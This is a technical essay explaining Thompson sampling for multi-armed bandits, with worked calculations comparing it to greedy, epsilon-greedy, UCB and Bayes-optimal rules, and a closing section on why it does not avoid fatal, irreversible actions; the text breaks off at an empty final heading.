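# Thompson sampling for bandits: how it explores, why it beats greedy rules, and why it does not avoid fatal outcomes

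## The bandit problem and Thompson's rule

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among actions whose payoffs are unknown. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each action's payoff, draws one random value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. It then uses the result to update that action's distribution before choosing again. William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, proposed the idea in 1933 with medical experiments in mind. The technology industry rediscovered it after decades of neglect, and *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that it is now widely used online. The learner still tries doubtful actions occasionally and almost stops taking actions it knows to be bad. However, the rule does not exclude an action because a single bad result would be final.

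### A repeated choice with hidden odds

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018) introduces the subject with a gambler at a machine that has several levers, each with its own unknown odds. An arm can also be a drug, with the patient's recovery as the reward, or a web advertisement, with a click as the reward. In the simplest version, every play ends in success (reward 1) or failure (reward 0), and each arm has a fixed, unknown success rate.

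The problem is hard because each play gives the learner both a reward and information about the arm played. As far as the learner can tell, the arm that looks best earns the most now. Trying another arm probably earns less, but it may show that the other arm is better, and the learner can use that knowledge in every later round.

The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the reward it lost compared with always taking the best action. Suppose arm A succeeds 60% of the time and arm B 40%. Each play of B then adds 0.2 to the regret, so a learner that plays B fifty times has a regret of 10 successes. Regret is calculated from the true averages, so a play of B adds 0.2 even if it happens to succeed. A learner cannot calculate its own regret because it doesn't know the true success rates, but someone who does know them can use regret to compare methods. If a learner settles on the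 wrong arm, its regret grows by the same amount with every play, whereas if it settles on the best arm, its regret stops growing.

### Probabilities for an unknown success rate

Before seeing any data, the learner assigns a probability to every possible success rate of an arm. These probabilities are the prior. After each result, Bayes' rule updates them to the posterior by giving more weight to the rates that made the result likely. Suppose the learner starts with all rates equally probable and then sees one failure. The probability of a failure is 0.9 if the success rate is 0.1, and 0.1 if the success rate is 0.9, so the low rate is now nine times as probable as the high one.

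When each pull of an arm either succeeds or fails, a beta distribution makes it easy to update the learner's beliefs about the arm's success rate. Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the distribution's curve, whose height at a success rate θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. Each success adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. The learner's estimate of the success rate is the distribution's average, α/(α+β). The curve narrows as α and β grow, so its width reflects how sure the learner is of that estimate.

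### The algorithm, with one example worked

With those curves in hand, Russo and colleagues write the rule as a short loop:

1. Start every arm at Beta(1,1).
2. Draw one random value from each arm's current curve.
3. Play the arm whose draw is highest.
4. If the play succeeded, add one to that arm's α; if it failed, add one to its β. Leave the other arms alone and go back to step 2.

They also warn that the value in step 2 is a plausible success rate, such as 0.47, though readers often mistake it for a simulated success or failure.

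Suppose arm A has 6 successes and 4 failures, so its posterior is Beta(7,5), and arm B has one failure and no successes, so its posterior is Beta(1,2). The posterior means are 7/12, or about 0.583, for A and 1/3 for B. B's draw will still beat A's about 19% of the time.

If A's draw is a, B's draw beats it with probability (1−a)². This is the area to the right of a under the curve for Beta(1,2), a straight line falling from 2 to 0. The chance that the learner plays B is the average of (1−a)² over A's curve. Since a is a success rate for A, (1−a)² is the chance that A fails twice in a row, so the average is the learner's probability of two failures in a row. The first failure has probability 5/12, and the second has probability 6/13 once the first is added to the record. The product is 30/156, or 0.192, so the learner plays B a little less than one time in five.

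If B fails again, its curve becomes Beta(1,3), the square becomes a cube, and a third factor of 7/14 halves the probability of choosing B. Another failure would multiply that probability by 8/15. If B's second trial succeeds instead, its curve becomes Beta(2,2), and the same averaging method gives a probability of 5/13.

| B's record | B's curve | Estimate for B | Chance of playing B next |
|---|---|---|---|
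| 1 failure | Beta(1,2) | 0.333 | 0.192 |
| 2 failures | Beta(1,3) | 0.250 | 0.096 |
| 3 failures | Beta(1,4) | 0.200 | 0.051 |
| 1 failure, 1 success | Beta(2,2) | 0.500 | 0.385 |

The table assumes that A's record stays at 6 and 4. B never has the higher estimate in these rows, but the learner always has some chance of playing it. After one failure, that chance is 0.192. The learner then gives B a 1/3 probability of succeeding on its next trial, which would raise the chance to 0.385, and a 2/3 probability of failing, which would lower it to 0.096. The expected chance after that trial is 1/3 × 0.385 + 2/3 × 0.096 = 0.192. On average, the learner does not expect the next trial of B to change the chance of playing it.

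### Probability matching

The 0.192 is also the learner's posterior probability that B is the better arm. In general, *the learner plays each arm with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one*, and almost every argument about the rule uses this property. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines the algorithm by this property and treats drawing values as a convenient way to carry it out.

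The random draws come from the same curves that describe the learner's uncertainty about the true success rates, so the chance that B's draw is the highest must equal the probability that B's true rate is the highest. The learner needs only one draw per arm and never has to calculate that probability, which could be laborious with many arms.

An example from Russo and colleagues shows the effect of this matching. A learner has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 successes from the first and 400 from the second. It has tried a third arm only three times, with one success. The second and third arms have practically the same estimated success rate, 0.4, but Thompson sampling plays the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It still plays the third arm because, after only three trials, that arm could turn out to be better than the first, whereas the second is almost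 certainly worse.

This probability reflects the learner's beliefs, so it depends on the prior. If the learner in the earlier example had started B at Beta(1,4), perhaps because treatments like B seldom work, the same single failure would have left B with a chance of 0.029 instead of 0.192. The matching property does not guarantee that the learner's probabilities are sensible.

### Thompson's two papers and the long neglect

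Thompson was concerned about patients in trials that compare two treatments. The orthodox method is to give each treatment to half the patients and wait for the results before choosing one, so half of them receive the worse treatment until the trial ends. In *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a survey of the field's history, Jacko (2019) quotes Thompson's 1933 defence of using data, "however meagre", to guide any action that cannot wait for more. Thompson thought the problem mattered most where data accumulate slowly or where "the individuals treated are valuable". He proposed computing the probability P that one treatment is better than the other, and giving that treatment to a share P of the next patients.

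Whether this was already randomization is debatable. In *Celebrating 70*, an interview by Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), Don Berry, a statistician who has designed many adaptive cancer trials, said that Thompson wrote of fixing a "fraction" of patients and did not quite say that chance should decide each patient's treatment. Berry also quotes Thompson, who thought the method was not the best possible but was likely to bring "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

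*On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) justifies a share of exactly P by symmetry. If a share f of patients receives treatment 1, the risk of giving someone treatment 1 when it is the worse one is Q × f, where Q = 1−P. The corresponding risk for treatment 2 is P × (1−f). The two risks are equal only if f = P, and their total is then 2PQ.

The symmetry argument is a rather weak justification for Thompson's rule. In the example above, the rule has a total probability of 0.31 of giving the next patient the wrong treatment, whereas a doctor who simply chose treatment A would be wrong with probability 0.19. Thompson's rule is therefore worse for the next patient. Any advantage must come from what the doctor learns for later patients, which the symmetry argument doesn't address.

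In the 1935 paper, Thompson also carried out the rule with a cardboard box and ball bearings. The box held white balls for one treatment and black balls (dulled in copper sulphate) for the other, one more of each colour than the number of times that treatment had been tried. Thompson shuffled the box, let the balls line up at random along its long side, and read them from left to right. The records of A and B above would require 11 white balls and 2 black. Treatment A has 4 failures and B has 1, so the rule chooses A if the fifth white ball comes before the second black one, and B otherwise. It therefore chooses B when both black balls are among the first 6 of the 13 places. Two balls can be placed in 6 places in 15 ways and in 13 places in 78 ways, so the probability of choosing B is 15/78, which is again 0.192.

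The agreement arises because shuffling the box amounts to drawing a failure rate for each treatment from its posterior and choosing the treatment with the lower rate, which is modern Thompson sampling done by hand. Among eleven uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, the fifth smallest follows Beta(5,7), the posterior for A's failure rate. The larger of two such numbers follows Beta(2,1), the posterior for B's.

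Thompson tested the box on treatments with known failure rates. In four runs of 40 trials, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The box assigned the treatment that always failed 5, 9, 7 and 5 times, compared with 20 under an even split. In a harder comparison, with failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2, the worse treatment received 23 of 100 trials in one run and 14 of 100 in another. Thompson also tried a few deliberately unfavourable starts and was pleased at how quickly the box reversed them.

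The same paper extends the box to any number of treatments, with one kind of ball for each. A treatment's chance of selection still equals its probability of being the best, by the reasoning about random numbers just given, though Thompson declined to say so. The formula he used, which multiplies together the chances of beating each rival separately, does not give this probability. For three untried treatments, it gives each a one in four chance, while a box with one ball of each kind gives one in three.

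According to Jacko, the mathematician Herbert Robbins posed the two-armed problem again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, and the name "two-armed bandit" first appeared in 1956. Peter Whittle, another mathematician, recalled that the problem had so worn out Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Researchers looked for optimal solutions and paid little attention to Thompson's rule, about which nobody had proved much. Russo and colleagues count several independent rediscoveries of the rule, including ones in 1997 and 2000, before two articles in 2010 and 2011 reported strong practical results and started the current interest in it.

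The rule has several names, partly because of this history. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, treat "posterior sampling", "Thompson sampling" and "probability matching" as names for one algorithm. Statisticians who run clinical trials class it as a type of response-adaptive randomization, as *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) does.

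### The rules it competes with

The simplest alternative is the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest current estimated reward. With the records above, a greedy learner plays A and keeps playing it unless A's results lower its estimated reward below B's 1/3.

The ε-greedy rule follows the greedy rule most of the time but, with a small fixed probability ε, chooses an action at random. With two arms and ε = 0.1, it chooses B with probability 0.05 whenever A has the higher estimate, whether B has failed once or a hundred times.

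An upper-confidence rule (UCB) plays the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Jacko describes, the estimate is the arm's success frequency and the bonus is √(c × ln(t+1)/n), where t is the number of plays so far, n is the number of plays of that arm, and c is a constant. With c = 2, as in the original version, A scores 0.6 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0 + 2.23 = 2.23, so the learner plays B. Jacko found in numerical tests that a value near 0.18 did best. With that value, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.67, so the learner plays A. Unlike Thompson sampling, the rule uses chance only to break ties, and its choices depend heavily on c.

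The Bayes-optimal policy is the plan with the highest expected total reward under the learner's prior, including the later reward gained from what it learns. Its choices depend on how many plays remain. With one play left, it takes A, as the greedy rule does. With many thousands left, it would use some of them to try B, because a 19% chance of a better arm for the rest of the run outweighs a few probable failures.

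The optimal plan is hard to compute because the standard method works backwards from every possible record at the end of the run, and the number of records grows quickly. Jacko could store the complete plan for two arms and 1,440 plays on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, which was more than most people had thought feasible, but each extra arm multiplies the work. The Gittins index is a neater solution for problems that never end and whose rewards are discounted by a constant factor at each play. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) cites the index as the reason one might call Thompson's rule suboptimal. The criticism is fair, and Thompson had conceded as much in 1933.

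### Drawing a whole hypothesis

So far each arm has had its own curve, and a result from one arm has taught the learner nothing about the others. In many problems, though, a result from one arm does tell the learner something about others. The more general form of the rule uses hypotheses, each a complete account of how rewards depend on actions. The learner gives each hypothesis a probability, draws one from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if it were true, and updates all the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Separate arms are the special case in which a hypothesis is a list of success rates, one for each arm.

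A doctor thinks an outbreak is bacterial with probability 0.8 and viral with probability 0.2. If it is bacterial, an antibiotic works 80% of the time and an antiviral 30%. If it is viral, the antibiotic works 30% of the time and the antiviral 70%. Under Thompson sampling, the chance of taking an action is still the total probability of the hypotheses under which it is best (probability matching), so the first patient gets the antibiotic with probability 0.8. If the antibiotic fails, the doctor updates both hypotheses. The failure had probability 0.2 if the outbreak is bacterial and 0.7 if it is viral, so the weights become 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the probability of a virus rises to 0.14/0.30, or 0.47. The next patient gets the antiviral with probability 0.47, although nobody has tried it yet.

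This form also works for problems with far too many actions to list. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter learning the quickest way to work through a network with 184,756 possible routes. The commuter keeps a distribution for the travel time on each road. Before each trip, he draws one time per road and uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest route for those times. He then drives that route and updates the distributions for the roads on it, which improves the estimates for every other route that shares one of those roads.

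In a bandit problem, an action earns a reward but doesn't change the learner's situation. When actions do change the situation, a hypothesis must also describe those changes, and the best response to it is a plan covering many steps. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces this extension of Thompson's rule to work by Malcolm Strens in 2000. In a later version, described in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), the learner draws one complete environment at the start of each episode, computes the optimal policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends.

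## Worked cases: getting stuck, repeating known mistakes, and refusing a good compromise

### A good arm that starts badly

Suppose the learner knows that arm A succeeds half the time but has never tried arm B, which actually succeeds 80% of the time. Its prior for B is Beta(1,1), so its estimate for B is also 0.5, and it breaks ties in favour of B. Each play of A adds 0.3 to the regret.

A greedy learner begins with B. After s successes and f failures, its estimate for B is (1+s)/(2+s+f), which is at least 0.5 exactly when s is at least f. The learner therefore stays with B until failures exceed successes. Then it switches to A and never returns to B, because playing A does not change its estimate for B.

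This chance can be calculated as in a classic problem about a gambler who starts with one coin, wins a coin with each success, loses one with each failure, and goes broke at zero. Let r be the chance of eventually going broke from one coin. The first bet leaves the gambler with no coins, with probability 0.2, or two coins, with probability 0.8. Going broke from two coins means falling to one and then to zero. Each fall has probability r, so together they have probability r². Therefore r = 0.2 + 0.8r², which has solutions 1 and 0.25. The Columbia University lecture notes *Gambler's Ruin Problem* show that r is the smaller solution whenever the odds favour the gambler. That solution is the chance of losing a bet divided by the chance of winning it, here 0.2/0.8.

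The greedy learner thus gives up the better arm for good in a quarter of runs, usually after failing on the first play. Its expected regret grows indefinitely, by about 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 per round. After 1,000 rounds the average regret is about 75, because a quarter of the runs have a regret of nearly 300 and the rest have none.

The greedy rule can also get stuck on a mediocre arm after a lucky start. Russo and colleagues' tutorial considers three arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all starting at Beta(1,1), with a random ranking to break ties. If the learner starts on the worst arm and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above 0.5 while its estimates for the others stay at 0.5. The gambler's formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.3/0.7 = 0.57 that a learner starting on the 0.7 arm never leaves it, and 0.75 for one starting on the 0.8 arm. Each arm is ranked first a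 third of the time, so the greedy rule settles permanently on a wrong arm in at least 44% of runs.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, call the false belief behind such a trap a decoy. A decoy makes a worse arm look best but gets that arm's average reward right. In the example above, "A's success rate is 0.5 and B's is 0.3" is a decoy, since no number of plays of A can contradict it. They prove that a greedy learner has some chance of playing the worse arm forever whenever its possible hypotheses include a decoy. If the learner knew that the two success rates add up to 1.3, it could work out B's 0.8 from A's 0.5, and no decoy could exist.

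Thompson sampling starts less well here because it plays A in the first round half the time, while the greedy rule always starts with B because of the tie-break. Its advantage comes after an early failure on B. B's curve is then Beta(1,2), and a draw from it exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5² = 0.25. (The match with the greedy learner's 0.25 is a coincidence.) Playing A doesn't change B's curve, so the learner has the same 25% chance of returning to B in every round until it does. Each further failure halves the chance.

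| Failures in a row at the start | Probability of such a start | Chance of playing B in each round | Average wait for the next trial of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4 rounds |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.125 | 8 rounds |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0625 | 16 rounds |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.016 | 64 rounds |

Each time the wait doubles, the bad start that causes it becomes five times rarer, so bad starts add little expected regret. Averaged over every possible record of B, the learner plays A about five and a half times in an endless run, so its total expected regret is about 1.65. The greedy rule's expected regret passes that figure by round 25 and keeps growing.

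Randomness matters here because playing A does not change the learner's beliefs. Russo and colleagues use a similar problem, in which one arm pays 1/2 and another pays either 3/4 or 1/4, to show that a learner whose choice depends only on its beliefs, with no chance involved, must play the known arm for ever once it chooses it. An upper-confidence rule can return to B without randomness because its bonus for B grows as the rounds pass. With the constant of 0.18 that did best in Jacko's tests, a learner whose first play of B failed would play A three times and return to B in the fifth round.

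The Bayes-optimal policy can also abandon B for good, but only after comparing the expected successes with and without another try of B. Suppose B has failed once and three plays remain. Playing A three times earns 1.5 successes on average. Trying B again and then making the best choices earns an average of 1/3 + 1/3 × 1.05 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.35, so the policy abandons B. The greedy rule would abandon B after the same record even with thousands of plays left.

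### Arms already known to be bad

Now suppose that one arm has failed in all 20 of its trials and another has succeeded in 15 out of 20, so their curves are Beta(1,21) and Beta(16,6). As in the earlier calculation that gave 0.192, the chance that the bad arm has the higher draw equals the probability the learner assigns to the other arm failing many times in a row, in this case 21. That probability is 6/22 × 7/23 × … × 26/42, or 0.00000012, so Thompson sampling picks the bad arm about once in eight million rounds.

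The ε-greedy learner, again with ε = 0.1, has a fixed 5% chance of playing the bad arm each round. Over a million rounds, it would play that arm 50,000 times on average, while Thompson sampling at its current rate would play it 0.12 times. If the true success rates are 0 and 0.75, the ε-greedy learner would average 37,500 fewer successes than if it had always played the good arm.

ε-greedy wastes more of its exploration on known bad arms as the number of such arms grows. Suppose there are a hundred arms, and the learner knows that one is good and 98 are bad but has barely tried the last. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 makes 98% of its random choices among the bad arms and randomly picks the doubtful one only about once in a thousand rounds. Thompson sampling concentrates its experiments on the doubtful arm.

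Thompson sampling avoids large random losses in the sense that it almost never picks, by chance, an action that has already done badly many times. This protection depends on the learner having seen those bad results. If the learner above also had an untried arm at Beta(1,1), that arm's draw would beat the good arm's with probability 6/22, or about 0.27, even if a single failure on it would be fatal.

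An obvious fix for the ε-greedy rule is to shrink ε over time. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, an essay in favour of Thompson sampling, Scott Garrabrant objects that the learner may still fail to explore when it matters. Suppose there are two actions, and the learner chooses at random with probability 1/n on day n. It wrongly believes that the better action gives a terrible reward, but only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its chances of trying the better action on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability that it never tries the better action on any of these days is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29, in which case it makes the wrong choice on all of them.

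Under Thompson sampling, a learner that assigns 10% probability to the truth has at least a 10% chance of trying the better action on each of those days until it does. It will therefore try that action eventually, and one trial is enough to refute the false belief. If the belief were true, however, that trial would bring the terrible reward.

### A compromise that is never the best

Thompson sampling only takes actions that are best under at least one hypothesis, so it never chooses an action that is nearly best under every hypothesis but best under none.

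A comment on Garrabrant's essay calls Thompson sampling "too perfectionistic" and gives the example of a suitcase with a six-digit lock. On each turn, the learner can guess the combination or pass. A correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess earns 1, and passing earns 9. Each of the million combinations is a hypothesis, and under each one the best action is to enter that combination, so Thompson sampling never passes. Its first guess earns 1.000009 on average, while passing would have earned 9.

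In a long enough run, guessing until the lock opens earns more than always passing. The learner needs about 500,000 guesses on average, and each wrong guess earns 8 less than passing, for a total loss of about 4 million. After that it earns 1 more per turn than a learner that always passes, so it catches up around turn 4.5 million. In another version of the problem, the commenter lets the learner enter a combination when it passes and see whether it was right, while still earning 9 either way. Thompson sampling still guesses in this version, even though the long-run gain no longer justifies it, because passing gives all the same information.

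The commenter also points out that the result depends on how the learner divides its uncertainty into hypotheses. If the learner instead has a single hypothesis that the combination is random, passing is the best action under that hypothesis until the learner finds the combination. Its overall probabilities are the same as before, but it behaves completely differently. This seems to me the more serious objection, because Bayes' rule does not determine how to make that division.

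In reply, Garrabrant partly concedes the point. One could instead let the hypotheses bargain directly over rewards, but the outcome would depend on which reward counts as zero. Thompson sampling avoids that problem by treating each hypothesis as a vote for the action that is best if that hypothesis is true, and it has good long-run guarantees.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes the same weakness in a bandit problem with n+1 arms. Arm 1 always pays 1−ε, where ε is a small number (here unrelated to random exploration). One of the other n arms always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the learner doesn't know at the start which one pays. Thompson sampling ignores arm 1 and tries the others one at a time until it finds the one that pays 1, which takes about n/2 plays on average. Over n rounds, it loses about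 n/2 compared with always playing the best arm. The Bayes-optimal policy plays arm 1 throughout and loses εn.

With n = 100 and ε = 0.005, those losses are about 50 and 0.5. The comparison assumes that the learner discounts future rewards, so that each round counts γ times as much as the one before, and that ε is less than (1−γ)/(2−γ), which is about 0.0099 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting, a learner that finds the perfect arm earns 0.005 more per round than one that settles for arm 1, so it needs roughly 10,000 rounds to make up the reward it lost while searching.

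Leike and colleagues also show how the choice of hypotheses can remove the problem. The learner can add a hypothesis that averages all the others and give it a prior close to 1. Because this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the learner's beliefs as a whole, evidence never changes its probability. The learner then draws it nearly every time and follows the Bayes-optimal policy. This works in theory, but it requires computing that policy, and Thompson sampling is attractive largely because it avoids doing so.

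### Settling for a satisfactory arm

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) proposes a more practical remedy called satisficing Thompson sampling, after Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough option. The learner starts with some ordering of the arms and a tolerance D. It draws a hypothesis as usual, but then plays the first arm in the order whose reward under that hypothesis is within D of the best. With D = 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

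The main example has infinitely many arms. Each arm has a fixed reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a single play reveals it. Ordinary Thompson sampling never plays the same arm twice, because some untried arm always has a sampled value higher than the best reward found so far. Its average reward therefore stays at 0.5 per round. With the same discounting as before, its total regret is 1/(2(1−γ)), which is 50 for γ = 0.99.

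A satisficing learner keeps the first arm whose reward is at least 1−D. It rejects 1/D − 1 arms on average, which adds at most 1/(2D) to its expected regret. The arm it keeps falls short of 1 by D/2 on average, which adds at most D/(2(1−γ)) over the rest of the run. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.1, each part is at most 5, so the regret is at most 10 instead of 50. Setting D to √(1−γ) makes the two bounds equal and gives the general bound that Russo and Van Roy prove, 1/√(1−γ). For γ = 0.9999, that bound is 100, compared with 5,000.

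The satisficing rule can also have an advantage in less artificial problems. Russo and Van Roy simulated 400 actions whose rewards depended partly on shared features and partly on the individual action. Over the first 50 rounds, the satisficing rule earned an average of 1.21 per round, while ordinary Thompson sampling earned 0.67.

The remedy solves the lock problem only if the tolerance is large enough and passing comes early enough in the order. Passing is within 1 of the best reward but not within 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.5 changes nothing. With a tolerance of 1, the learner always passes if passing comes first in the order. If passing comes last, the drawn combination comes before it and the learner keeps guessing. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) describes an earlier version of the rule that favours arms the learner has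 already played. Under that version, the learner would pass for ever after passing once, but nothing would make it pass the first time. Someone therefore has to recognise that passing is a good compromise and set up the rule so that the learner chooses it.

Satisficing also brings back a mild form of getting stuck, since the learner may keep choosing an inferior arm forever. Unlike with the greedy rule, the designer chooses roughly how much reward to give up per round.

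A small tolerance doesn't help when the neglected action is useful mainly for the information it gives. Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which one of k arms pays 1 and the others pay nothing, while an extra action pays at most 1/2, and the exact amount reveals which arm is the winner. With 1,000 arms, one play of the extra action identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never takes that action and needs about 500 tries on average. They point to information-directed sampling, which weighs an action's expected regret against the information it would give about which action is best. This method handles the problem well but needs more computation.

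### How far the numbers depend on the example

The greedy learner's 25% chance of abandoning B assumes that B succeeds 80% of the time. If B succeeded 52% of the time, the chance would be 0.48/0.52, or 92%, but the learner would lose only 0.02 expected successes per round by abandoning it. If the success rates of better arms were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a greedy learner would abandon 39% of them.

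Earlier data also matter. If the learner is first given ten trials of B, the chance of abandoning an 80% arm falls from 25% to about 1.5%, but for the 52% arm it falls only from 92% to 86%. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), which studies a series of people who each choose what looks best to them, gives a general result of this kind. When the arms are close enough, the guaranteed chance of failure falls only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of initial samples, so quadrupling the data only halves it.

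We can use calculations like these to prove that a rule has a particular weakness and to explain how it arises, but not to work out how often a hospital or a website will face a problem like the million-combination lock, or a good arm that fails on its first trial. That frequency depends on the actual mix of arms and on how much the learner knows at the start.

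## A worked case: one action may be fatal

A learner that guesses a wrong combination, or gives up too early on a good arm, can still play the next round. Suppose instead that it has a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5 in every round, and a second action that it has never tried and that may be fatal. Either the second action gives a reward of 1 in every round (probability 0.1), or the first try is fatal and the learner receives no reward from then on (probability 0.9). The learner starts with exactly these two hypotheses and probabilities, and it learns nothing about the second action by playing the safe one.

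### What each rule does

The untried action is best under the favourable hypothesis, and the safe action is best under the fatal one. Thompson sampling draws the favourable hypothesis with probability 0.1, so it takes the untried action with probability 0.1 in the first round. If it takes the safe action, it learns nothing, so the probability is still 0.1 in the next round. On average, the learner first takes the untried action in the tenth round. The chance that it hasn't yet done so after n rounds is 0.9^n, which is 0.35 for 10 rounds and 0.005 for 50. Nine in ten learners that try the action die, so the chance of being dead is 0.59 after 10 rounds and 0.79 after 20, and it approaches 0.9.

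The greedy rule's estimate for the untried action is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so it never tries that action. The Bayes-optimal policy looks ahead and also refuses, however long the run, because with N rounds left, trying the action earns 0.1 × N on average and playing safe earns 0.5 × N. In the earlier examples, a long run made experiments worthwhile because the learner could use what it found. Here, a bad result ends the run, so the learner has no rounds left in which to use it.

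An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 picks the untried action with probability 0.05 per round, so it takes longer to die but is still certain to die eventually. Reducing ε to 1/n on round n delays death but does not prevent it, because the probabilities of trying the action still sum to infinity. An upper-confidence rule gives an untried action an infinite bonus, so it tries the action at the start.

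| Rule | Chance of trying the action each round, until the first try | Long-run chance of death | Average reward over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| ε-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.9 | 105 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.1 | 0.9 | 104 |
| Upper-confidence | tries it within two rounds | 0.9 | about 100 |

The two rules that reject the action do so because of the numbers in this example, and neither gives death any special weight. If the favourable hypothesis had probability 0.6, an agent following either rule would take the action in the first round and die with probability 0.4.

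### The same choice when failure is cheap

Now suppose the bad outcome is an ordinary failure that the learner survives. The untried action gives a reward of either 1 every time or 0 every time, with the same probabilities as before.

Until it first tries the risky action, Thompson sampling behaves exactly as it did in the fatal case. If the try fails, the learner loses 0.5, drops the favourable hypothesis and chooses the safe action for the rest of the run. If it succeeds, the learner gains an extra 0.5 in every remaining round. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling earns 549.1 on average. The Bayes-optimal policy now tries the risky action in the first round and earns 549.55, while the greedy rule still earns 500. Trying the action raises the expected total reward whenever more than nine rounds remain.

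The same random choices therefore earn almost the best possible average in one problem and about a fifth of it in the other. Thompson sampling cannot adjust to the difference, because the hypotheses have the same probabilities and the same best actions in both problems.

### A death worth minus one million

So far death has counted as 0, since a dead learner earns nothing. A designer who finds that too mild might record it as −1,000,000. This changes the learner's average over 1,000 rounds from 104 to about −900,000, but the probability of trying the action stays at 0.1. The fatal hypothesis already favoured the safe action, and it cannot favour it any more than that. *The rule asks which action is best under each hypothesis, and never by how much.*

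The Bayes-optimal policy does depend on the value assigned to death. With 1,000 rounds to play and death worth 0, it would take the untried action if the chance of death were below one half. If death were worth −1,000,000, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 2,000.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) shows this indifference in another form. It proves that, with two arms, the rule chooses as if it were picking an expected next reward x to minimise (m − x)² + νx. Here m is the average reward of someone who knows which arm is better, and ν is the covariance between the difference in the two arms' rewards and the sign of that difference. A larger ν makes the rule give up more immediate reward to explore. In the fatal case, counting only the next round, ν is 0.18 when death is worth 0 and about 180,000 when death is worth −1,000,000. The minimising x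 falls from 0.46 to about −90,000, but the rule still tries the action with probability 0.1 because the increase in ν offsets the larger loss.

Qu and colleagues present the formula as a way to understand and improve the rule, and they do not discuss death. The indifference arises because, once the learner has drawn a hypothesis, it acts for that round as if the other hypothesis were certainly false.

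### Why the mistake is fatal

Ignoring the size of a loss would do less harm if the learner could learn the truth without trying the risky action. Suppose each play of the safe action had a 0.2 chance of revealing which hypothesis is true. The Bayes-optimal policy would play the safe action until the truth was revealed, and would never die. Thompson sampling wouldn't wait. It would try the risky action before the truth was revealed in 0.1/0.28, or 36%, of runs, and would die in 32% of all runs.

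*Musings on Exploration*, an essay on decision theory, argues that most real dangers do leave such evidence elsewhere. Small nuclear tests, for example, show what a full arsenal would do. The essay says that an agent should explore when it expects the knowledge to be worth the reward it gives up and does not expect to fall into a trap, meaning a low-reward situation it can never leave. Exploring forever in an environment with such traps guarantees catastrophe. The essay's examples of experiments to avoid include launching the full arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground.

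When the bad outcome is only a small loss, the learner still finds out only by trying, but it has the rest of the run to use what it learned. Death also distorts what the survivors believe. Suppose a learner thinks an action is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 5% chance of killing it at each play. After 50 plays without harm, it puts the probability that the action is dangerous at 7%. That reasoning is correct, but if the action is dangerous, 92% of such learners are dead by then, and the remaining 8% all believe it is probably harmless.

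Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and plans to maximize expected reward. As long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance that its present course will kill it tends to zero, whatever the true chance.

Finally, the learner's model may have no category for death. In the beta model of the first section, the closest thing to death is one more failure. Martin and colleagues define death as the agent receiving no further observations or rewards. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent then acts as if death were worth 0, although nobody specified that value in its design.

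Leaving the value of death at an implicit zero can be dangerous. Martin and colleagues show that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are all negative. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 from every reward in the present case, so that the safe action gives a reward of −0.5 and the good outcome gives 0. Death still counts as 0, because a dead learner receives no reward to subtract from. The untried action is now best under both hypotheses, so Thompson sampling is certain to take it in the first round. The value of death therefore affects Thompson sampling only when it changes which action is best under a hypothesis.

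### Dangers inside a hypothesis

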